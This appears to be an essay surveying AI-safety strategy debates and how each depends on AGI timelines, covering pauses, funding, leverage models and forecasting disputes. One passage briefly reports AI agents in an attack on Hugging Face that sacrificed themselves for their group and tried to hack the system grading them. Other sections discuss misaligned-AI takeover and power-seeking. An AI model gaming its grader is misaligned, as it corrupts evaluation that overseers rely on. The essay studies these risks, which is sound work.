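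The choice between pausing now and pausing later also depends on timelines. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) responds to people who want to wait until AI reaches human level, when it could help with safety research. Supporters of an early pause argue that by then there would be more money to lose by stopping, and that anyone with access to a capable model could carry on in secret. A commenter in *We can pause early (before AIs pose significant risk) at little cost* thinks current evidence mostly rules out AI becoming very dangerous before it speeds up research much. These arguments concern the order of events, which could stay the same even if the events happened later. But the two pauses would start a few years apart if AI reached human level in 2033, and about four decades apart if it did so in 2070. Few people would accept a pause that long to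 make it easier to enforce.

Opponents also warn that an early pause could backfire, because the public might conclude it had been pointless and refuse to support another. One supporter replies that this might have been true of a pause in 2023 but is unlikely in 2026. That reply works only if danger is near. A supporter who expects AI in 2070 would do better to argue that a first pause would create the institutions and the precedent for a second.

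The leader of PauseAI US, a group campaigning for an indefinite pause, denies that the case for a pause depends on timelines. The leader argues that people should choose proposals that don't have to change with each new forecast, and that a pause would still help if AI moved faster than expected. But as part of the same argument, the leader claims that catastrophe has been too likely and too close for at least two years, and that AGI has more or less arrived. The case for a pause holds if transformative AI is expected in 2028 instead of 2031, but if it were expected in 2070, only someone who thought even forty years was too little time to make AI safe would demand a pause now.

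The July letter needs only a weaker premise about timelines. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed it because he thought it would be negligent to have no plan, though he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary. A one-in-ten chance of needing tools for a slowdown by the late 2030s could justify starting work on them, but the work would no longer be urgent. Jason Wolfe, another signatory from OpenAI, called it urgent because many experts think an intelligence explosion is plausible within two years. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the letter for playing down the chance of AI destroying civilisation, a criticism that would apply whatever the timeline.

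### Misaligned AI or people seizing power

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts about how AI might go wrong. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is misaligned AI taking over, but that view met more opposition than the interviewer had expected. A growing rival concern is that a small group or an authoritarian state will use obedient AI to take power permanently.

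Leaders polled before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security rated whether each problem should get more or less of the field's resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Human takeover with the help of AI averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted it to get more. Misaligned AI averaged −0.14. Respondents whose median estimate for AGI was 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI, while those with later medians leaned substantially towards fewer. The organisers attribute the negative average almost entirely to the later group. None of the respondents held long timelines, so even differences among short timelines can evidently be associated with different priorities.

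A plausible reason for this pattern is that a person can use AI to seize power only if the AI obeys. The more likely researchers are to solve alignment, the larger this danger becomes relative to the danger from misaligned AI. Suppose they have a 70 per cent chance of solving it in time, and that if they do, there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody uses obedient AI to take over. The risk from misaligned AI is then at most 30 per cent, and the risk from people is 14 per cent. If extra time raises the chance of solving alignment to 90 per cent, the first risk falls to at most 10 per cent and the second rises to 18 per cent, so the order of the two can reverse.

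The survey does not establish that expected AGI dates caused the difference. People who worry most about misaligned AI may belong to circles that also expect AGI early. Jan, a critic of the survey, also found the question confusing. Some respondents may have voted for more of everything, while others may have assumed that any increase required a cut elsewhere.

Both dangers would remain if AI arrived in 2070, though their relative size is hard to predict. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* lists a higher risk of AI takeover among the consequences of short timelines, which supports the survey's pattern. Longer timelines would give society more time to prepare for other challenges, which might lower *m*. But authoritarian countries would also be likely to control more of the future, making human misuse a greater concern. Amodei would want at least as much as he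 does now to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, and Lifland would want at least as much to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know how to build it safely. Attention would probably shift towards human misuse, so the dispute depends partly on timelines.

### Quick policy or training and institutions

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Amodei, describes politics as very slow. In four years, AI went from barely writing a line of coherent code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, and legislatures do not usually work that fast. People who accept that AI is moving faster than legislatures tend to favour policies that governments could adopt within a year or two. The alternative is to train more people and build competent institutions before they are needed. Forethought points out that longer timelines let the field grow its resources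 further before the critical period.

This dispute depends heavily on when transformative AI arrives. Someone who begins five years of training in 2027 will finish in 2032. They will have one year to use what they learned if transformative AI arrives in 2033, and 38 years if it arrives in 2070. With the later date, governments would also have time to pass laws in the usual way and amend them after seeing how they worked. The only reason left to hurry would be the chance that AI arrives earlier than expected.

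Supporters of training have adapted their proposals to short timelines. In their memos, the Summit's attendees broadly agreed that the field lacks talented people more than it lacks money, yet when asked which areas most needed significantly more resources, respondents most often chose advocacy and policy. One respondent reconciled the two by proposing to recruit experienced people who could soon lead organisations, rather than students. There would be much less reason to pass over students if AGI were expected in 2070 rather than 2033.

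Belief in short timelines appears to affect what people choose to work on. The leader of PauseAI US describes people abandoning projects that might not reach full strength until 2029, then spending months looking for something faster, which usually turns out to be worse. The 2026 post *Societal impacts research has no timeline* similarly complains that people with short timelines dismiss research on how people use AI and how it affects society as something for those with long timelines. The post argues that if AI goes well, society will need this research whether the change comes in three months or thirty years, and that a fast change leaves less time to adapt.

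Both accounts rest on personal impressions, but they come from people who think the field pays too much attention to dates. The argument about societal impacts also only partly succeeds. It shows that the research would be useful under any timeline, but people who set priorities must also consider how much of it anyone can finish in time and how likely AI is to go well. If short timelines make a bad outcome more likely, someone who expects them has a reason to give this research lower priority, even if they agree that it would be useful.

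### Questions about the technology itself

Some disputes, such as how hard alignment is, concern what AI systems are like, and changing the expected timeline could not settle them. Soares describes experts as split between those who give AI a 2 to 20 per cent chance of destroying civilisation and those who put the chance at 90 per cent or more. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, falls between these views. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports his estimate that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 per cent, because the risk depends so much on how hard people try.

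Greenblatt's estimate shows why people often confuse the difficulty of alignment with the chance of solving it in time. Suppose alignment would take researchers fifteen years to solve. The problem would be equally hard whether AI arrived in 2033 or 2070, but researchers would probably fail by the first date and could finish decades before the second. Lifland and Amodei could still disagree about whether the work needs many years or only one or two, but if AI were not due until 2070, nobody would have to settle this before acting.

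Another such question is whether highly capable AI systems tend to seek power. Amodei has written that the usual argument for this contains a hidden assumption that such a system would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. In the discussion of *On the adolescence of technology*, a commenter replies that people have argued carefully for this conclusion. Either could be right whether such a system arrives soon or late, because the answer depends on how training shapes an AI's goals.

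The date does affect which evidence is relevant. We learn something about the methods companies use now from the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents sacrificed themselves for their group's success and tried to hack the system grading them, and from the tests in which Leike found newer models better behaved. Both sides should take this evidence seriously if the systems of 2033 are developed directly from today's models. But if transformative AI arrives in 2070 by some other method, they would have to rely on general arguments about intelligence and goals, as people did before 2020.

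Short timelines frame nearly all of the field's disputes about what to do next. If advanced AI were not expected until 2070, each of these disputes would end or the relative strength of the two sides' arguments would change. In some of the field's disputes, though, both sides would still have a case without short timelines.

| Dispute | What changes if the date moves to 2070 | Dependence on short timelines |
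|---|---|---|
| Pausing AI now or slowing it by months | Neither proposal is urgent, and the case for acting now mostly fails | Dependent |
| Quick policy or training and institutions | The case for hurrying fails, except as insurance | Dependent |
| Developing tools for a future slowdown | A small chance of early AI still justifies some work, but it is less urgent | Partly dependent |
| Relying on AI to do alignment research | Both sides keep their arguments, but people have time to try other approaches first | Partly dependent |
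| Theory or experiments on current models | Theory gains, and experiments are worth less if future systems work differently | Partly dependent |
| Misaligned AI or people seizing power | Both dangers remain, with attention probably shifting to human misuse | Partly dependent |
| Priority of societal impacts research | It is useful at either date, but researchers could finish more of it | Partly dependent |
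| How hard alignment is | The difficulty is the same, though researchers have more time | Independent |
| Whether capable systems seek power | Nothing, though evidence from current models may be less relevant | Independent |

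## Arguments about which timelines to plan for

People can plan for an early date without thinking it the likely one. The value of planning for a date depends on its probability and on leverage, which is how much difference a given effort makes if AI arrives then. Suppose someone gives transformative AI a 20 per cent chance of arriving within five years, and thinks a year of their work would do five times as much good in that case as it would if AI came later. Preparing for the early date is then worth 0.2 × 5 = 1, and preparing for a later one is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the early date is the better one to prepare for even though they think it is four times less likely. If early arrival has probability p, preparing for it is better whenever its leverage is more than (1 − p)/p times that of late arrival. This threshold is 4 times at 20 per cent and 9 times at 10 per cent.

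The field's choice of projects doesn't clearly show when its members expect AI to arrive. An organisation whose projects all finish by 2029 may employ people who expect AI by then, or people whose median estimates are in the 2040s but who think the world would cope without their help if AI arrived that late.

### Greenblatt's case for early dates

Ryan Greenblatt made this case in a comment on *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord's essay of March 2026. Greenblatt agrees with many of Ord's points but thinks that most people in the field, or at least most of its talent, should focus on short timelines. The argument has three premises:

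- Short timelines have more leverage. Fewer people work on the problem now than will later, plans can be more specific because less will have changed, and the danger is greater, which Greenblatt thinks makes most kinds of work more valuable. People may also think more practically about a near date than a distant one.
- Early dates are probable enough to matter. Greenblatt gives a 25 per cent chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and a 50 per cent chance that it will within five.
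- Work aimed at early dates usually stays useful if AI arrives later, whereas work aimed at late dates transfers less well in the other direction.

Greenblatt hardly needs the first premise, because at even odds any advantage in leverage is enough to favour the early date. Ord, who gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, would need to think early work had four times the leverage to favour the same date. Greenblatt therefore plans for a date he also believes in, and the leverage argument matters more for people whose median forecasts are later than his.

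Greater danger can also reduce leverage, and Greenblatt notes that the claim that it raises leverage depends on his views about risk. If a project improves the odds of avoiding catastrophe by a small, fixed proportion, it raises the probability of avoiding catastrophe, q, by an amount proportional to q(1 − q), which is largest when q is one half. If the world has a 50 per cent chance of surviving early AI and a 95 per cent chance of surviving late AI, the project helps about five times as much in the early case (0.25 against 0.0475). If the chances are 5 per cent and 50 per cent, it helps about five times as much in the late case. Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on*, a summary of the considerations on both sides, calls the first pattern "firefighting" and the second "playing to your outs". Believing that early AI is more dangerous therefore doesn't settle which date deserves more effort.

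Greenblatt states the premise about transfer as an expectation and gives no examples. Delaney supports it by appealing to option value, arguing that people who prepare for an early date will still have time to make a new plan if that date passes uneventfully. But Delaney adds that some work, such as building a community, takes years of sequential effort and can't be rushed at the end.

### Hedging or betting

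Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He defends this wide range by pointing to the disagreement among informed people. In his view, anyone with a narrow forecast must think it very unlikely that those who disagree see the matter more clearly, although they should see it more clearly about half the time.

People with a wide forecast should not simply plan around whichever date in it they like. Ord compares a government minister who does so to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The mayor needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and should also start earthworks that would take years to finish.

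Ord thinks governments neglect preparation for short AI timelines, and that AI safety researchers may be neglecting work suited to long ones. He approves of hedging, by which he means giving early arrival somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He thinks the field already hedges strongly and may have gone further and bet on early arrival. He is unsure, because the whole range of work is hard to see, but he notices many more appeals for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones.

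The neglected work matters partly because the world will be different if AI arrives in 2035. The United States will have held two more presidential elections, and nobody knows who will be in power. Different companies may be leading the field, and export controls may have pushed China to build a strong chip industry. High unemployment could make voters demand regulation that looks impossible now. People who warned of imminent danger may have lost credibility. Ord concludes that the field should be less willing to compromise its values to please the current leaders of companies and governments, and should spend less time following daily AI news.

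Ord estimates how much value is lost when work comes too late, using the example of a book that takes about five years to have an effect. With a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. With Greenblatt's probabilities, it would keep about half, if full automation of AI research would make it useless. These estimates differ by a factor of 1.6. Ord says a person's best option is commonly several times better than their second best, so a disagreement about dates of this size would often leave the choice unchanged.

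The calculation leaves out leverage, though. If the book would have done twice as much good in the early case, it loses a third of its value by missing that case, rather than a fifth. Ord accepts that such effects can outweigh the risk of finishing late. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after they account for these considerations.

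One of Ord's examples of slow work that paid off is Giving What We Can, a charity pledge organisation he co-founded in 2009, which more than 10,000 people have joined. Another is the field of AI governance, which Allan Dafoe was trying to found ten years ago. Ord also nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he feared AGI was too close. He selected these successes, so they show that slow work can pay off but not how often it does.

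In July 2026, Ord told Wiblin in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin 2026) that individuals do not each need to hedge against every timeline. He said that someone who can do useful work now should do it, and someone with a rare chance to spend a decade building an institution should take it, as long as the field as a whole covers each plausible timeline. He added that someone whose half-finished project becomes obsolete may feel like a "chump" but could still have been right to start it.

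Michael Dickens replied to Ord's essay that the field hedges too little against early arrival. Researchers are less likely to solve alignment if they have less time, so Dickens thinks they should put less effort into solving it and more into gaining time. In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, Dickens (2025) makes a similar complaint about research on the problems that would remain if alignment were solved, including the welfare of AI systems, permanent mass unemployment and the risk of building mistaken ethics into a superintelligence. People usually respond to these problems by writing a research agenda and funding others to pursue it. Dickens compares the problems to philosophical questions that have seen little progress in 300 years and does not expect much in the next ten. Dickens considers several alternatives, such as having AI of roughly human ability solve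 the problems before anyone builds superintelligence, and on balance prefers a pause.

One researcher who works on inequality and the concentration of power largely agreed, but had no idea how to help bring about a global pause and could at least see ways for research to help. Another reader asked why human-level AI would fail at problems that people can solve. Dickens worries that an intelligence explosion could come before AI gets good at philosophy. AI will probably get good at AI research first, since nobody knows how to grade philosophical work well enough to train on it.

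Ord and Dickens could both be right, because they are describing different parts of the field. Alignment researchers may be concentrating on what they can finish in two years while people who study the ethics of AI proceed as if they had thirty. Dickens also doesn't assume, as people who make the leverage argument usually do, that the date is fixed and people can only choose how to prepare for it. A successful pause would delay the date, giving slow projects a better chance of finishing in time.

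### Comparing 2027, 2035 and 2045

The most detailed attempt to compare leverage is Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor from January 2026. They imagine AI fully automating AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leave aside how likely each date is, and divide the good that people can do into two kinds:

- takeover impact = reduction in the risk of AI takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover
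- trajectory impact = improvement in the value of that future × probability that there is no takeover

Arguments for early leverage usually concern only risk reduction. MacAskill and Taylor point out that preventing a takeover is worth less if the future it saves is likely to go badly for other reasons. They each estimated the chance of clearing each of four further hurdles, assuming the world had avoided takeover and cleared the earlier ones.

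| Chance of... | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76 / 80 / 75 per cent | 80.1 / 86.5 / 80.1 per cent |
| avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97 / 96 / 95 per cent | 98.5 / 97 / 95.5 per cent |
| giving power to enough people with good values | 57 / 65 / 55 per cent | 16 / 19.5 / 13.7 per cent |
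| avoiding serious failures of reflection or compromise | 50 / 55 / 40 per cent | 34.5 / 41.6 / 40.1 per cent |
| all four | 21 / 27 / 16 per cent | 4.4 / 6.8 / 4.2 per cent |

(Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 16 per cent, although the note prints 0.14.)

Taylor's numbers imply that preventing takeover is worth about 30 per cent more in 2035 than in 2027, and MacAskill's imply about 55 per cent more. A researcher who could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore need to cut it by 1.3 to 1.6 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. The note suggests that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately can probably do this. Funders probably can't, because new organisations cannot usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in two years, so the note favours dates nearer 2035 for them.

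The estimates are fragile. MacAskill's and Taylor's estimates of the chance of a very good future in the 2027 case differ by a factor of five, mostly because MacAskill is much stricter about which values are good enough. They also say that on another day they might have put the highest value on the earliest date. The low figures for 2045 depend heavily on the expectation that China is more likely to dominate by then and that Chinese dominance would make rule by a handful of people more likely. A reader who doubts either claim should rate 2045 higher. Even if the estimates are wrong, the multiplication shows that a larger reduction in risk is not enough to establish higher leverage.

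For trajectory impact, the note tentatively favours planning for dates around 2045, because the world is more likely to have avoided takeover if it had longer to prepare. This gives an answer to Dickens, since people can reasonably research the ethics of AI in case AI arrives late, even though the research may be useless if it arrives in 2027. Greenblatt finds this the most persuasive reason to plan for longer timelines, but he doubts that improving the future in this way should take up a large share of the field's work, or that such work has more leverage if AI comes late.

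Delaney weighs similar considerations and adds others, for instance that many people in the field are young and will have more influence later, and that the Trump administration seems unlikely to listen to advocates of AI regulation. The reasons to favour early dates seem a bit stronger to Delaney, who suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's timeline instead of the median.

This rule moves planning dates by very different amounts when applied to forecasts from earlier in 2026. It moves Kokotajlo's planning date only from 2030 to early 2029. It moves Ord's from 2038 to about 2033, if his probability rises evenly between 2031 and 2038. LEAP's experts, whose overall median is about 2057, would plan for about 2044. A modest adjustment for leverage therefore does not make people with long timelines act like people with very short ones. The typical LEAP expert would plan for 2030 only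 if they thought early work had many times the leverage of late work.

### Why slow projects may get nothing

Even if everyone agrees on the right probabilities, their separate decisions can produce the wrong mix of projects. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who expects AGI around 2075 because current systems seem to lack some necessary ideas, argued this in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023). Suppose ten funders rank the same thirty projects in the same order, and each can support three. If the top three would all produce results within ten years, all ten funders support them, and the best slower project, ranked fourth, gets nothing. Each funder has chosen sensibly on its own, but nobody has checked whether a tenth contribution to the top project does more good than a first contribution to the fourth.

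The neglect can then sustain itself. People stop proposing slow projects because they do not expect funding, and funders are not troubled by the lack of good ones because they think AGI is near. Benson-Tilsen's main example of neglected work is enhancing human intelligence. If only enhanced people could solve alignment, then having them a year sooner is worth almost as much as delaying AGI by a year. Benson-Tilsen also thinks that nobody will solve alignment within five years, and that everyone will therefore die if AGI comes that soon. On that view, working for the late case is "playing to your outs", or planning for the case in which people could still survive.

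A simple model shows how much the late case could deserve. The numbers are an illustration and not anyone's estimates. Let AI arrive early with probability 0.6 and late with probability 0.4, and let the good done in each case grow as the square root of the share of the budget aimed at it, so that four times the money does twice the good. If a share s goes to early arrival, the expected value is

V(s) = 0.6√s + 0.4√(1 − s)

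This is greatest when an extra dollar does as much good on either side, which happens when s/(1 − s) = (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25. The best split is therefore about 69 per cent for early arrival and 31 per cent for late, which yields 0.72. Spending everything on early arrival, the more likely case, yields 0.60, about 17 per cent less.

If work for early arrival counts double, as it might if Greenblatt is right about leverage, the weight of 0.6 becomes 1.2 and the best split is 90 to 10 in favour of early arrival. Ignoring late arrival then loses only about 5 per cent of the achievable value (1.20 instead of 1.26). The result is even more sensitive to other assumptions. In the table below, each row after the first changes one assumption from the first.

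| Assumption | Best share for late arrival |
|---|---|
| Original model | 31 per cent |
| Early work counts double | 10 per cent |
| Returns diminish more slowly (share to the power 0.8 instead of 0.5) | 12 per cent |
| If AI is late, early work can replace late work at a quarter of its effectiveness | 0 per cent |
| If AI is late, early work has a quarter of the value but cannot replace late work | 25 per cent |

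Greenblatt's premise about transfer therefore matters more than the premise about leverage. If a dollar of quick work can do a quarter of what a dollar of slow work would have done, there is no case for reserving money in case AI arrives late. If quick work is useful but serves a different purpose, most of the case still holds. Experiments on current models may partly replace slow work on alignment theory, but they cannot replace a project to enhance human intelligence, so Benson-Tilsen's argument is strongest for slow projects that have no quick substitute.

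### What funders support

The public data cannot show whether funders neglect slow projects. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grants and best guesses, gives 2026 figures by funder that add up to about $1.8 billion, with some double counting. A search found no figures broken down by how long projects take to produce results.

More than half of that money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder's president, Emily Oehlsen, writes that her own timelines have shortened and that one team, started in 2025, works out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. The other AI teams work by subject and hedge across different timelines. Oehlsen thinks most of the funder's work is worth doing even if timelines are long. This sounds like the hedging that Ord recommends, but outsiders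 cannot tell how large the hedge is without amounts for each team.

Some of the conditions for Benson-Tilsen's problem are present. Oehlsen expects to keep turning down good proposals to concentrate on the most important ones. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, the funder has so few people to investigate grants that millions of dollars can go unspent for another year. As its timelines shortened, it also put more effort into creating organisations to fill urgent gaps, and closed an open call for proposals to free up staff. In the comments, someone qualified to assess projects on enhancing human intelligence described asking staff whether it was worth applying and getting no answer. One unanswered inquiry is weak evidence, especially when the organisation is short of staff. However, Benson-Tilsen's problem arises when many funders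 decide separately, and a funder with more than half the money can choose to set aside a share for slow work.

The grants would be hard to classify by timeline in any case. Only 12 days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million towards an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety. Ord gives founding an institution as an example of slow work, but the funder moved quickly because it thinks AI may come soon. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research that could produce useful results in two years or in fifteen.

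Delaney suggests analysing how much of the field's effort goes towards each timeline, and a reader proposed a table that rates each kind of work by its leverage at different dates. Delaney's analysis would test Ord's suspicion that the field is betting on short timelines. Finding that slow work gets a small share of the effort would not be enough to confirm that suspicion, because the share justified under the model above ranges from zero to about a third, depending mainly on whether quick projects can replace slow ones.

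## Safety researchers who expect a later date

Surveys have found few safety researchers with long timelines, and none among the 59 leaders who answered questions from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security. But a few people in or near the field have publicly argued for later dates, and their colleagues' responses are on record.

Detailed replies and invitations to debate are the easiest signs to find that researchers who expect a later date are getting a hearing. A stronger sign is an opponent changing a forecast or plan, although opponents also change their minds for unrelated reasons. Jobs and grants need to be considered separately, because people may enjoy arguing with a colleague whose projects they would never fund. Researchers are sidelined if they publish but get no answer, or get answers but no support. They are absent if they have left the field or never entered it, and the public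 record rarely shows why.

### Benson-Tilsen's missing ideas

The clearest case is Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he gave AGI a 3 to 10 per cent chance of arriving in the following 10 to 15 years and a further 40 to 45 per cent chance in the 45 years after that. His median was about 2075, and he called these numbers rough guesses. If the second probability is spread evenly over the 45 years, the chance by 2046 is between 10 and 23 per cent, lower than the one in three that LEAP's experts give. By AGI he meant a system that gains power as humanity did, by figuring out how to figure things out. He thought a narrower AI could also have enormous effects, so his median for transformative AI could be earlier than 2075.

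Benson-Tilsen defended his view in a long written dialogue with the alignment researcher Abram Demski, *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). At various points before and during the exchange, Demski put the chance of superintelligence by about 2030 at 50 or 60 per cent. Benson-Tilsen put the chance of AGI by then at 0.5 to 1 per cent.

Benson-Tilsen argues that general intelligence probably requires several ideas about algorithms. Computers don't contain these ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge. Evolution found them through a vast search that could favor a change to the brain for its benefits over twenty years of an animal's life. AI researchers mostly test their changes on short tasks with clear scores, so they tend to find improvements that help with such tasks. Nobody has strong evidence that researchers already have most of the necessary ideas, and someone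 who doesn't know how many are missing should spread their forecast over many decades.

In reply to the objection that language models already do a great deal, Benson-Tilsen argues that they got most of their abilities from people. A child works out what a chair is largely alone and then learns the word for it, whereas a language model takes the concept from human writing. That writing records the results of thinking but leaves out nearly all the false starts, so a model trained on it learns little about how people reach new ideas. He also thinks that when a machine does something that seemed to need general intelligence, observers rightly raise their opinion of the machine but fail to conclude that the task needed less general intelligence than they had supposed.

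Demski compared AI progress to water behind a dam, which had risen exponentially for years without anyone worrying and was now several feet deep. Benson-Tilsen answered that the recent rise was a poor guide to the next one, because the water came from a second dam upstream whose gates were now fully open. The second dam stood for the stock of human writing.

### Demski's replies

Demski conceded that language models could explain category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, as well as a textbook, but made basic mistakes once a question departed from the textbook. Demski also withdrew an early argument that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped near human level, acknowledging that models that learn from human data might well stop there.

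The main reply was that companies keep finding new ways to train models. A model that only imitates text can at best match what people write. Training on human ratings, which companies added in 2022, raises the limit to what people can recognise as good. Since 2024 companies have also trained models on problems with checkable answers, which raises the limit to what people can test, including performance far above their own. Demski saw no reason why companies would stop finding new methods.

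Demski also doubted that models fundamentally need huge amounts of data. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition, researchers trained models on about as much language as a person learns from, and the models became as competent as GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Benson-Tilsen responded that these models were much worse than current ones. Demski thought the result was impressive for such small budgets and expected a larger effort to do far better.

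Mateusz Bagiński, who had attended an earlier live debate between the two, argued that each time someone fixes one weakness in language models, another appears, so forecasters should expect weaknesses that nobody has yet described. Demski answered that people trying to make AI more capable can keep trying after each failure, unlike people trying to make superintelligence safe, who may not survive their first. Bagiński accepted this for the long run but pointed out that the dispute was about 2030, and repeated attempts take time.

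The two disagreed most about whether AI needs to be creative to speed up AI research. Demski thought it didn't. He argued that a professor's idea can take generations of graduate students thirty years to build, and that an AI that could only write good code might reduce this to weeks, letting people test every idea in the literature. Benson-Tilsen doubted that such help would more than double the speed of the research that matters. In his view, most scientists never have the kind of idea that is needed, a lucky few have one, and ten times as much free time wouldn't produce ten times as many. He added that the leading companies weren't looking for those ideas.

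Demski considered what superintelligence by 2030 would require. The computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about 3.55-fold a year, or more than 500-fold in five years, but money for this growth would probably run out between 2028 and 2030. Demski gave growth in computing power alone no more than a 10 per cent chance of being enough. Major changes in training method had arrived roughly every two years, leaving time for only one or two more before AI would have to provide serious help with research. Demski wasn't sure this was plausible and cut the estimate from 50 to 30 per cent.

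Demski's 20-point cut, to 30 per cent, strongly suggests that Benson-Tilsen's arguments got a hearing. It also matters for planning, because at 30 per cent the early date deserves priority only if it has more than about 2.3 times the leverage of the later one. But Demski had admitted at the start that his median was decades after talking to Benson-Tilsen and a few years after talking to Kokotajlo. The cut came at the end of a long exchange with Benson-Tilsen, so it may partly reflect who Demski was talking to as well as the argument. Benson-Tilsen didn't change his view, and said he still couldn't explain in Demski's terms how anyone reached even 30 per cent.

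### The mathematics of 2026

Benson-Tilsen listed some things that language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years:

- come up, on their own, with many mathematical concepts as interesting and relevant as those of human mathematicians
- do insightful science on their own
- match the models of the time after training on 300 times less data (he later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times)

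He also said that a model creating interesting concepts would really shorten his timelines, even if people already had those concepts, provided the model reached them independently. His example was "Cantor's Diagonal from scratch", a proposal he credited to a researcher named Hänni. The name refers to Cantor's argument that some infinities are larger than others.

In 2025 Benson-Tilsen and Demski agreed that language models did badly at anything truly new. Demski had found that a model asked to prove a new theorem typically assumed what it was supposed to prove, and that newer versions only made the error harder to spot. Since then, AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so this is no longer a fair description of the best models.

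The proofs don't strictly meet Benson-Tilsen's conditions. People had posed both problems, a mathematician guided the search for the Riemann proof, and settling a conjecture is different from producing many concepts that mathematicians want to use. Computers can also check proofs, which makes mathematics the kind of clearly scored work that Benson-Tilsen considers a poor guide to general intelligence. Still, mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and it is hard to believe that a system that could only reuse existing ideas would have contributed something crucial to the proof.

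How much the proofs should change someone's mind depends on how surprising they would be if current methods lacked most of the necessary ideas. Suppose a person gives a 2 per cent chance that the methods already contain most of them. If the proofs are 20 times as likely when the methods contain these ideas as when they don't, the chance rises to about 29 per cent. If they are only 3 times as likely, it rises to about 6 per cent. Benson-Tilsen's advice to think less of a task once a machine has done it amounts to choosing a low multiple. Demski pointed out the danger that a person can do this after every success, so that creativity always means whatever AI can't yet do. Benson-Tilsen partly avoided this by naming his tests in advance. But he gave his figure of 0.5 to 1 per cent more than a year before the proofs, and it is now much harder to defend.

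Researchers with short timelines still treat coming up with new ideas as a separate and harder problem for AI. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) predicts that by the end of the year AIs will succeed half the time at software tasks that would take a person years or even decades. The prediction covers only tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need little new thinking.

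### Benson-Tilsen's place in the field

Benson-Tilsen expects AGI late but still argues that governments should ban it. He wrote that the chance of AGI by 2030 was obviously above 0.1 per cent, and that imposing even that much risk of killing everyone was atrocious. His case for stopping now therefore doesn't depend on a short timeline.

By spring 2025, Benson-Tilsen described himself as "mostly disengaged" from arguing about timelines, apart from some comments he called shrill. His later exchange with Demski drew thousands of words of comments. One reader thought he was right about many things but that his timelines were still far too long. He caused some of the friction himself. He accused people who think AGI needs just one more ingredient of having poisoned the discussion for five years, and another participant told him that his reply to one of them hadn't helped.

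It is less clear whether anyone will fund the work Benson-Tilsen recommends. In December 2025 he published a case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes human genetic engineering. This fits his belief that enhancing human intelligence is one of the best responses to AI risk. The appeal is not evidence that funders have turned the project down. At least one opponent changed a forecast after debating him, but there is no comparable evidence that anyone changed a plan or a budget.

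### Erdil's shrinking wait

Ege Erdil is a borderline case because he forecasts AI rather than working to make it safe, but he has argued with some of the safety field's best-known forecasters for three years. In *AI Timelines* (2023), Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues compared their forecasts for when AI could do 99 per cent of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

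The other two relied on models that estimate how much computing power advanced AI needs and when companies will have it. Erdil gave such a model a 50 per cent chance of capturing all or most of what matters, and said that if he were sure of it he would roughly agree with Cotra. If the model was wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a long wait. He therefore gave a one in three chance that AGI would take more than 75 years, and a one in five chance that it would take more than 175.

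A forecast built this way can change a lot when only the weights change. Suppose the computing-power model gives a 66 per cent chance within 19 years and 90 per cent within 40, and the alternative gives 3 and 10 per cent for the same periods. With equal weights, the median is 40 years (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5). Raising the computing-power model's weight to three quarters lowers the median to about 19 years (0.75 × 0.66 + 0.25 × 0.03 ≈ 0.5).

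Erdil's median has in fact moved a long way.

| When Erdil gave it | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI could do 99 per cent of fully remote jobs | 40 years, or about 2063 |
| Early 2025 | AI could do any job that people could do remotely | 30 years, or about 2055 |
| By early 2026 | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |
| November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

Only the first two are long timelines. The 2040 date is 13 or 14 years away, about as long as Cotra expected to wait in 2023, when hers was the middle of the three forecasts.

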